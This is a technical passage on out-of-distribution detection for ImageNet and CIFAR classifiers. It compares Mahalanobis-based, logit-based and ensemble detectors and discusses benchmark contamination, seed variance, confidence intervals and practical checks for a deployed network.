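On OpenOOD's ResNet-50, the relative Mahalanobis score had a near-OOD AUROC almost 22 points higher than the plain score's, although both use the same features. It also slightly beat MSP and MaxLogit. On the contrastive network, however, its FPR95 was 90.2%, so subtracting the background distance does not replace normalisation. Janiak and colleagues found the largest gains from the relative score on networks pretrained on other data but not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. With it, some of these networks matched or beat their fine-tuned counterparts on NINCO.

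KNN, which already uses normalised features, performed about as well as MaxLogit on the 44 networks. On the 12 transformers, its average FPR95 was 40.1%, much better than MaxLogit's but worse than plain Mahalanobis's.

ViM, the detector from the paper by Wang and colleagues, combines logits and features. It has four steps:

1. Shift the features so that the constants $b$ drop out of the linear layer, and find the directions in which the training features are largest (1,000 directions for ResNet-50).
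2. For a new image, measure the length of the residual $r$, the part of its feature vector outside those directions.
3. Multiply this length by a constant $\alpha$ to get a virtual logit $z_0 = \alpha\lVert r\rVert$. The constant makes the average virtual logit on the training images equal to their average maximum logit.
4. Add $z_0$ to the logits as if it belonged to an extra class, apply softmax, and use the probability $p_0$ of the extra class as the score.

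A high score means an unusual image. Rearranging the softmax formula shows how the two parts combine:

$$\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} = z_0 - \log\sum_{k} e^{z_k}$$

ViM thus ranks images by the scaled residual minus the negative energy. For the earlier example with logits of 5, 2 and 1, the negative energy is 5.07. Two images with these logits have the same energy score, but an image with a virtual logit of 3 gets a ViM score of 11%, and one with a virtual logit of 7 gets 87%.

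On the 44 networks, ViM's average FPR95 was about the same as plain Mahalanobis's and 7 points worse than Mahalanobis++'s. It did badly on the contrastive ResNet-50 (72.0%), probably because it also relies on unnormalised feature lengths.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD results

The overall averages hide a large difference between near- and far-OOD images. On the 44 networks, the average FPR95 was:

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
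|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.6% | 44.0% |
| MaxLogit | 62.0% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| GEN | 60.5% | 32.3% |
| KNN | 69.5% | 35.1% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 28.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 29.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 58.8% | 30.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 52.9% | 23.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 53.3% | 29.3% |

Plain Mahalanobis beats MaxLogit on far-OOD images and matches it on near-OOD images. KNN and ViM also beat MaxLogit on far-OOD images but do worse on near-OOD ones, both here and on OpenOOD's ResNet-50. A texture or an unfamiliar plant may move the features into a region that training images rarely occupy, while an animal closely related to a training class may not. Among the feature-based methods in the table, only the relative score and the two normalised scores clearly beat MaxLogit on near-OOD images.

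The split between near-OOD and far-OOD data also explains why normalisation appeared to fail on the newer ResNet-50, where Mahalanobis++ had a slightly worse overall FPR95 than the plain score. Mahalanobis++ lowered FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD data but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-OOD data. The better choice for this network depends on which of these kinds of images a system is likely to receive.

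### ID images inside the OOD test sets

The mislabelled ID images in these sets affect both metrics in a predictable way. Suppose that a share $c$ of an OOD set is really ID, and that a detector scores those images like any other ID images. The reported results are then

$$\text{FPR95}_{\text{reported}} = (1-c)\,\text{FPR95}_{\text{true}} + 0.95\,c, \qquad \text{AUROC}_{\text{reported}} = (1-c)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + 0.5\,c$$

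Bitterwolf and colleagues estimate $c = 0.416$ for SSB-hard, which would limit even a perfect detector to a reported AUROC of 79.2%. Since OpenOOD averages SSB-hard with NINCO, the highest possible near-OOD AUROC is about 90%. MaxLogit's 76.46% should be judged against that maximum rather than against 100%.

Contamination also shrinks the differences between detectors, multiplying them by $1-c$, or 0.58 for SSB-hard. On NINCO, Mahalanobis++ had an average FPR95 of 42.9% and MSP 58.9%, a gap of 16 points. Their near-OOD averages imply 62.9% and 72.3% on SSB-hard, a gap of 9.4 points. This is close to the predicted shrinkage, but the two datasets also differ in content, so the match may be partly luck.

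Bitterwolf and colleagues removed images containing ID objects from NINCO by hand. On this set, plain Mahalanobis leads MaxLogit by only 1.4 points (53.8% against 55.2%), and GEN beats both with 52.0%. Mahalanobis++ leads these scores by more on NINCO than on the near-OOD group as a whole, so its strong results don't depend on sets contaminated with ID objects.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that NINCO's images come from outside the process that produced ImageNet-1K. Even with ID objects removed, a detector may therefore respond to differences in how the images were collected, as well as to their content.

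### OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set

Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided this problem by searching for OOD images within the ImageNet-1K validation set. An earlier re-annotation of its 50,000 images had left 2,597 without a confirmed class. Two annotators examined each one, using a description from a language model, a reverse image search and pictures of similar training classes. A third annotator helped resolve disagreements. The researchers kept 655 images of things outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish originally labeled an electric ray. These images had passed the human checks when ImageNet was compiled, so they are easy to mistake for ID images.

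Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers. Mahalanobis++ or its relative version came first on six of them. Relative Mahalanobis++ had the lowest FPR95, 64.4%, on a linear classifier trained on the features of DINOv3-7B, a very large self-supervised network. On ResNet-50, even the best detector accepted 80.2% of the OOD images.

The best detector led the second-best by only 2.1 points on ResNet-50 and 2.8 on DINOv3-7B. With 655 images, an FPR95 of 64% has a sampling error of about ±3.7 points (95% confidence interval). The benchmark is clear evidence that all these detectors miss most such images, but only weak evidence of how they rank.

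The discovery also affects other ImageNet tests, which normally count these 655 images, 1.3% of the validation set, as ID. FPR95 allows a detector to reject 5% of ID images, and correctly rejecting all 655 would use up about a quarter of that.

### Results across training paradigms

Müller and Hein's 44 networks differ in many ways at once. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, varied the training method more systematically, mainly on CIFAR and TinyImageNet. They trained networks with three losses, using five seeds for each combination of architecture and training method, and compared 22 detectors. For each setting, they used a rank test to find the detectors that were statistically indistinguishable from the best.

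On VGG-13, a simple convolutional network, energy and MaxLogit were most often in this group for near-OOD images. For far-OOD images, it was most often scores based on the geometry of the features, such as NNGuide, which multiplies the energy score by a nearest-neighbour score. The near/far pattern from ImageNet therefore also appears with repeated training runs, though on smaller images. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading far-OOD detectors included ViM and the residual alone.

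On CIFAR, Mahalanobis++ beat the plain Mahalanobis score in 93% of the VGG-13 comparisons and 61% of those on transformers, but it was rarely in the leading group. In the study's ImageNet comparisons, it was the best detector in 34% of cases, more than any other, while the plain score was best in 6%. CIFAR results are therefore a poor guide to which detector will do best on ImageNet.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict a shortlist of good detectors from measures of neural collapse in the training features. A predictor fitted to VGG-13 networks worked well on ResNet-18, but on 47 ImageNet networks a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. They also note that no detector was best for every recipe in the study by Krumpl and colleagues.

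### Choosing a detector for an ImageNet network

Mahalanobis++ is the best-supported default for a modern transformer or a network pretrained on additional data. It needs the training features but no OOD images. The plain Mahalanobis score is preferable only in special cases, such as the larger "augreg" transformers, whose feature norms already vary little.

For a ResNet-50 like OpenOOD's, MaxLogit and energy are much safer than plain Mahalanobis, and the relative Mahalanobis score is a reasonable feature-based alternative for near-OOD images. ReAct and ASH did better still on that network, but they are risky on others. ReAct's AUROC was only 27.6% on the newer ResNet-50. Logit-based scores, among which GEN is worth considering, are also the practical option when the training data are unavailable. RankFeat is worth using only if a test on the particular network shows that it works.

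These recommendations rest mostly on one checkpoint per model. The average lead of Mahalanobis++ across 44 networks is unlikely to come from lucky seeds, but a lead of a few points on a single network is much less certain. On the contrastive ResNet-50, for example, Mahalanobis++ beat energy by 2.8 points in FPR95, and another training run could reverse their order.

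## Averaging several networks and reporting the spread

If one training run can produce a much worse detector than the next, an obvious remedy is to train several networks and average them. Fang and colleagues tested this on the networks whose spread they had measured. They trained $N$ networks with different seeds and averaged their outputs for each image:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

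The detector then scores $\bar h$ as if it came from a single network. What $h_i$ stands for depends on the detector:

- For MSP and energy, it is the vector of logits.
- For KNN, it is the penultimate feature vector. The detector averages first and normalises the average to unit length afterwards.
- For the Mahalanobis score, it is the feature vector at each layer the detector uses, so the class means and covariances describe averaged features. The input perturbation targets all $N$ networks at once.
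- For RankFeat, each network removes the strongest component of its own feature map and computes its altered logits. The detector averages these logits and takes the energy.

Ensemble RankFeat therefore never averages feature maps. Fang and colleagues attribute the large gains of RankFeat and Mahalanobis to features carrying more information than logits, but that explanation doesn't match the RankFeat procedure.

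Logits are easy to average because each logit corresponds to the same class in every network. Averaging them also lowers the score of images on which the networks disagree. If two networks give an image the logits (5, 0) and (0, 5), each has a negative energy of 5.01, but the averaged logits, (2.5, 2.5), have a negative energy of 3.19. If both networks had given (5, 0), the negative energy would have stayed at 5.01.

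### Averaging features that have no shared axes

Feature channels do not correspond across networks. Channel 17 might respond to fur in one network and to wheels in another, so it is surprising that averaging features works at all.

The mismatch is harmless if the second network's features are an invertible linear map of the first's, $h_2 = Ah_1$, and $I+A$ is also invertible. The average $\tfrac12(I+A)h_1$ is then an invertible linear map of $h_1$, so every Mahalanobis distance stays the same, by the invariance proof given earlier. Averaging therefore has no effect on the score in this case, and any gain has to come from differences that a linear map can't remove.

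Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble*, measured how close real networks come to this case. They used a small sample of training images to fit a linear map plus a constant between the features of two ResNet-18 networks, then checked whether it matched each test image's features in one network to the same image's features in the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, two networks with different seeds scored about 0.85, while two networks trained with different losses scored between 0.09 and 0.21. Such a map can therefore largely align features from different seeds, but even when it matches images correctly, the features may still differ along low-variance directions, which weigh most in the Mahalanobis score.

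The opposite extreme is a set of networks whose features vary independently. Suppose each network has $D$ Gaussian features with a within-class variance of 1, and an OOD image lies a distance $L$ from the class mean in each network. The alternatives to averaging features are joining the $N$ vectors into one long vector and averaging the $N$ Mahalanobis scores:

| Method | Added squared distance of the OOD image | Standard deviation for ID images | Ratio, relative to one network |
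|---|---|---|---|
| One network | $L^2$ | $\sqrt{2D}$ | 1 |
| Averaged features, perpendicular displacements | $L^2$ | $\sqrt{2D}$ | 1 |
| Averaged features, identical displacements | $NL^2$ | $\sqrt{2D}$ | $N$ |
| Joined features | $NL^2$ | $\sqrt{2ND}$ | $\sqrt{N}$ |
| Averaged scores | $L^2$ | $\sqrt{2D/N}$ | $\sqrt{N}$ |

Averaging features is the best choice if the OOD image shifts them in the same direction in every network. Averaging gains nothing if the directions are perpendicular, and opposite shifts cancel. Concatenating the feature vectors avoids cancellation, but five ResNet-50 networks have 10,240 features in total, and the inverse covariance matrix would take up about 420 megabytes.

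Fang and colleagues didn't test joined features, but they compared their method with ZODE, which converts each network's score into a p-value and combines the p-values. With the Mahalanobis score on four DenseNet121 networks, averaging features gave an average FPR95 of 67.6%, while ZODE gave 80.2%. On four ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the two methods had nearly equal FPR95 (41.2% and 41.5%), and ZODE had the higher AUROC. The DenseNet result suggests that displacements partly agree across networks. One possible reason is that features after a ReLU are never negative, so an image that weakly activates most channels moves the features in a similar overall direction whatever each channel responds to.

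### Gains and spread by ensemble size

The table shows FPR95 for the DenseNet121 networks trained on ImageNet-1K, averaged over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. The last two columns give the standard deviations in percentage points, averaged over the same four sets.

| Detector | 1 network | 2 | 3 | 4 | Spread, 1 network | Spread, 4 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.0% | 64.6% | 64.0% | 63.9% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
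| ODIN | 57.2% | 54.4% | 53.1% | 52.8% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Energy | 56.2% | 52.7% | 51.4% | 50.7% | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| GradNorm | 71.7% | 69.4% | 68.1% | 67.2% | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.4% | 75.0% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| RankFeat | 55.4% | 44.3% | 41.6% | 37.7% | 13.5 | 2.9 |

RankFeat gained the most, almost 18 points, and went from level with energy to 13 points better. The Mahalanobis score improved by almost 7 points, but its spread didn't shrink.

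The reported reductions in spread overstate the effect of averaging because the ensembles share networks. For each ensemble size, Fang and colleagues drew three random sets from the same five networks, so any two sets of four have at least three members in common. If an ensemble's result behaved like the average of its members' results, using four new networks for each ensemble would halve the standard deviation. Using distinct sets of four from the same five would cut it to a quarter, which is close to the drop for every detector in the table except Mahalanobis. With independent ensembles of four, the standard deviation would probably fall by closer to half.

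On ResNet-50, averaging four networks lowered RankFeat's mean FPR95 from 79.9% to 62.2%, which is still worse than a single network using the energy score (57.9%). The Mahalanobis score did not improve (83.2% with one network and 83.8% with four). But on CIFAR-10, averaging eight ResNet-18 networks reduced the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 on SVHN from 24.7% to 3.8%. Averaging helps most reliably with logits, and whether it helps the Mahalanobis score depends on the architecture.

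Xu and colleagues found moderate gains for KNN from averaging the features of three ResNet-50 networks. The average FPR95 on ImageNet-1K fell from 54.0% to 46.4%, although FPR95 on Textures rose from 11.8% to 17.7%. Varying the loss worked better than varying the seed. Three networks trained with different losses reached an average FPR95 of 30.7%, compared with 38.5% for the best of them alone.

Averaging the networks' energy scores instead of their logits also improves detection. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes. The averaged energy had a mean FPR95 of 43.4% over nine OOD sets, compared with 47.7% for single networks. Xia and Bouganis attribute the gain to the individual detectors making mistakes on different images, which lets averaging correct some of the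 mistakes.

Disagreement between networks was a poor score by itself, with a mean FPR95 of 78.8%. Networks can only disagree strongly if each is confident, and OOD images tend to make each uncertain. This matters when reading comparisons because some "deep ensemble" baselines measure disagreement. *Don't Collapse Your Features*, for example, sums the variance of each class probability over five networks.

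An ensemble doesn't guarantee a strong detector either. According to the survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), an ensemble with MSP did only slightly better than plain MSP on chest X-rays and much worse than ODIN.

### The cost of several networks

The computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of networks. Fang and colleagues trained one DenseNet121 in 61 hours on four V100 graphics processors, so their five needed about 1,220 processor-hours. One of their vision transformers took 138 hours on eight of the same processors.

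Every image also has to pass through all $N$ networks. Running them in parallel can avoid most of the added delay. Xu and colleagues measured 9.4 milliseconds for three ResNet-18 networks on one processor and 9.3 for a single one, but the computation still triples.

One larger network is an alternative to several smaller ones of the same total size, and the evidence on which is better is mixed. With the energy score on ImageNet-1K, three DenseNet121 networks had an average FPR95 of 51.3%, against 57.9% for one ResNet-50 with about as many parameters in total. On CIFAR-10, one wide ResNet did better, with 30.9% against 41.2% for three ResNet-18 networks of similar total size. These comparisons also change the architecture, so they don't isolate the effect of averaging.

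### What Proposition 1 proves

Fang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about linear classifiers. It assumes two classes, $y = \pm 1$, whose inputs are Gaussian with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A shifted version of the data has mean $y(\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta)$ and standard deviation $\gamma\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is an unknown direction of shift. Each network is a linear classifier $\operatorname{sign}(\theta_i^\top x)$, and the ensemble adds up the weights $\theta_i$. For a classifier $g$, the theorem considers the gap

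$$G(g) = \left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})\right|$$

where $\text{acc}$ is classification accuracy and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. Proposition 1 states that the ensemble's gap is at most the average gap of its members. Inserting the Gaussian accuracies gives

$$G(g_i) = \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\left|\cos(\theta_i,\Delta)\right|$$

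so the gap depends only on the angle between the weights and the shift.

The proof then assumes that all $\theta_i$ have similar lengths and point in nearly the same direction. Without that assumption the statement is false. For example, if two weight vectors of equal length lie 60° to either side of $\Delta$, each has a cosine of 0.5 with $\Delta$, but their sum points along $\Delta$ and has a cosine of 1, so the ensemble's gap is twice the average. If the weights do point the same way, the ensemble is the same classifier as its members.

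The gap in the theorem is between classification accuracies, and the shifted inputs still belong to the two training classes, so the theorem doesn't apply to detection. It doesn't bound AUROC or FPR95 or cover the spread between ensembles, so the evidence for averaging comes from the experiments.

### Confidence intervals for a handful of runs

Averaging is a remedy for someone deploying a detector. Someone comparing detectors has to report the spread, and a confidence interval does this in a way that accounts for the number of runs. For $n$ networks with a standard deviation of $s$, the 95% interval for the average is

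$$\text{mean} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

if results are roughly normal. The factor $t_{n-1}$ is 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Szyc and colleagues found standard deviations of 6.84 points for the Mahalanobis AUROC and 0.42 for MaxLogit. With these values the intervals are:

| Detector | 3 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | ±17.0 | ±4.9 |
| MaxLogit | ±1.0 | ±0.3 |

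Three runs are enough for MaxLogit here, but for the Mahalanobis score, which averaged 63.9%, they would leave a range from 47% to 81%. Narrowing that range to ±1 point would take about 180 networks.

These intervals are for the average over many networks, but a user usually has only one. After $n$ runs, the interval for the next network is $\sqrt{n+1}$ times as wide, which for Mahalanobis is still about ±16 points after ten runs. More runs narrow the interval for the average without making the next network more predictable.

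### Comparing detectors on the same networks

A seed that is bad for one detector is often bad for a similar one, so part of the spread cancels if both run on the same networks. The results of Fang and colleagues for energy and ODIN (here without its input perturbation) on iNaturalist are an example:

| DenseNet121 network | Energy, FPR95 | ODIN, FPR95 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.2% | 54.9% | 1.4 |
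| 2 | 52.9% | 50.6% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 53.2% | 51.6% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 53.3% | 51.5% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 60.9% | 58.1% | 2.8 |

ODIN is better by 2.0 points on average. Treating the two columns as unrelated samples gives an interval of ±4.8 around that difference, which is too wide to show which detector is better. The paired interval, computed from the five differences, is ±0.7, so ODIN's advantage on this OOD set is clear.

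Pairing helps less if most of the spread comes from one detector. On these networks, RankFeat's FPR95 averaged over the four OOD sets was 0.8 points lower than energy's, with a paired interval of ±14.7 points. Five training runs are therefore too few to tell which detector is better on DenseNet121.

### How often chance picks the winner

*Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2022) estimates how often repeating a standard comparison would change which method ranks first. The protocol it studies splits the classes of one dataset at random into ID and OOD classes, trains on the ID classes and averages the results over up to five splits.

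They ran five methods 1,000 times each on several datasets, using ResNet-18. From these runs they drew five per method, recorded which method had the highest average, and repeated this 10,000 times. On every dataset, ODIN, temperature scaling (which divides the logits by a constant before softmax) and OpenMax (which adds an "other" class) each had a substantial chance of having the highest average.

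They also counted how many runs a significance test needed to distinguish two methods. Five or fewer were enough for only six pairings of methods across all the datasets, and for some pairings even 1,000 were too few. A difference that 1,000 runs can't detect is probably too small to matter in practice. Their test treated the two methods' results as independent samples, so a paired test might have needed fewer runs.

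The random class splits caused only part of this variation. On a single fixed split of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, MSP's AUROC still varied considerably over 100 seeds. The study included neither the Mahalanobis score nor RankFeat. Their results spread more widely on image classifiers, so five runs would usually be even less conclusive for them.

### Recommendations and the price of following them

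Szyc and colleagues recommend that researchers report every relevant detail of training, use several training runs and give confidence intervals instead of single results. They concede that retraining is expensive for large models.

At the training speed Fang and colleagues report, ten ResNet-50s would take about 1,950 GPU-hours on V100s, a model from 2017. That is a lot for one paper but modest for a benchmark, because post-hoc detectors can all share the same networks. Fang and colleagues have released their trained networks, so researchers can test a new post-hoc detector on five ResNet-50s and five DenseNet121s without training any, and they have little excuse for testing it on only one ResNet-50.

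Few groups could repeat the pretraining of the largest models even once. Repeating only the fine-tuning with several seeds is feasible, but it would miss any variation that arises during pretraining. Results for these models are therefore best read as measurements of one network.

### Checking a single fixed network

Someone who deploys one fixed network doesn't need to know how other seeds would have turned out. The useful question is how well a detector works on that network, and the direct way to find out is to measure it:

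1. Collect OOD images that resemble what the system is likely to receive, and divide them into two parts.
2. Set each detector's threshold on held-out ID images.
3. Choose a detector, and any settings it has, using one part of the OOD images.
4. Measure the chosen detector on the other part.

A few hundred OOD images give a usable estimate of FPR95. With 500 images and an FPR95 of 30%, the sampling error is about ±4 points, which is small compared with RankFeat's variation between seeds.

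Two further checks need only ID images. The first is whether feature norms vary widely within a class. If they do, the network resembles those that benefited from Mahalanobis++ in Müller and Hein's tests, so the normalised score is worth including among the candidates.

The other check is to look at the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. If some are near zero, the score may depend on regularisation. It also helps to compare how far training images and held-out ID images lie from their own class means. If the average squared distance is much larger for the held-out images, the covariance estimate doesn't carry over well to new images.

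Neither ID check can show where a network will place OOD images. In the earlier two-feature example, with variances of 1 and 0.01, an OOD image at (0.5, 0.5) has a squared distance of 25.25 and is easy to reject. If another network has the same ID features but places that image at (0.5, 0.05), the squared distance is 0.5 and the detector accepts it. The ID norms and spectrum are identical for both networks. Other geometric predictors computed from ID features can't show where OOD images will be either, even if they correlate with detection performance across many models.

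Good results on one kind of OOD image may not carry over to another, as with RankFeat on the vision transformers. Fine-tuning or retraining the network changes its features, so the measurements on OOD images have to be repeated after every update.
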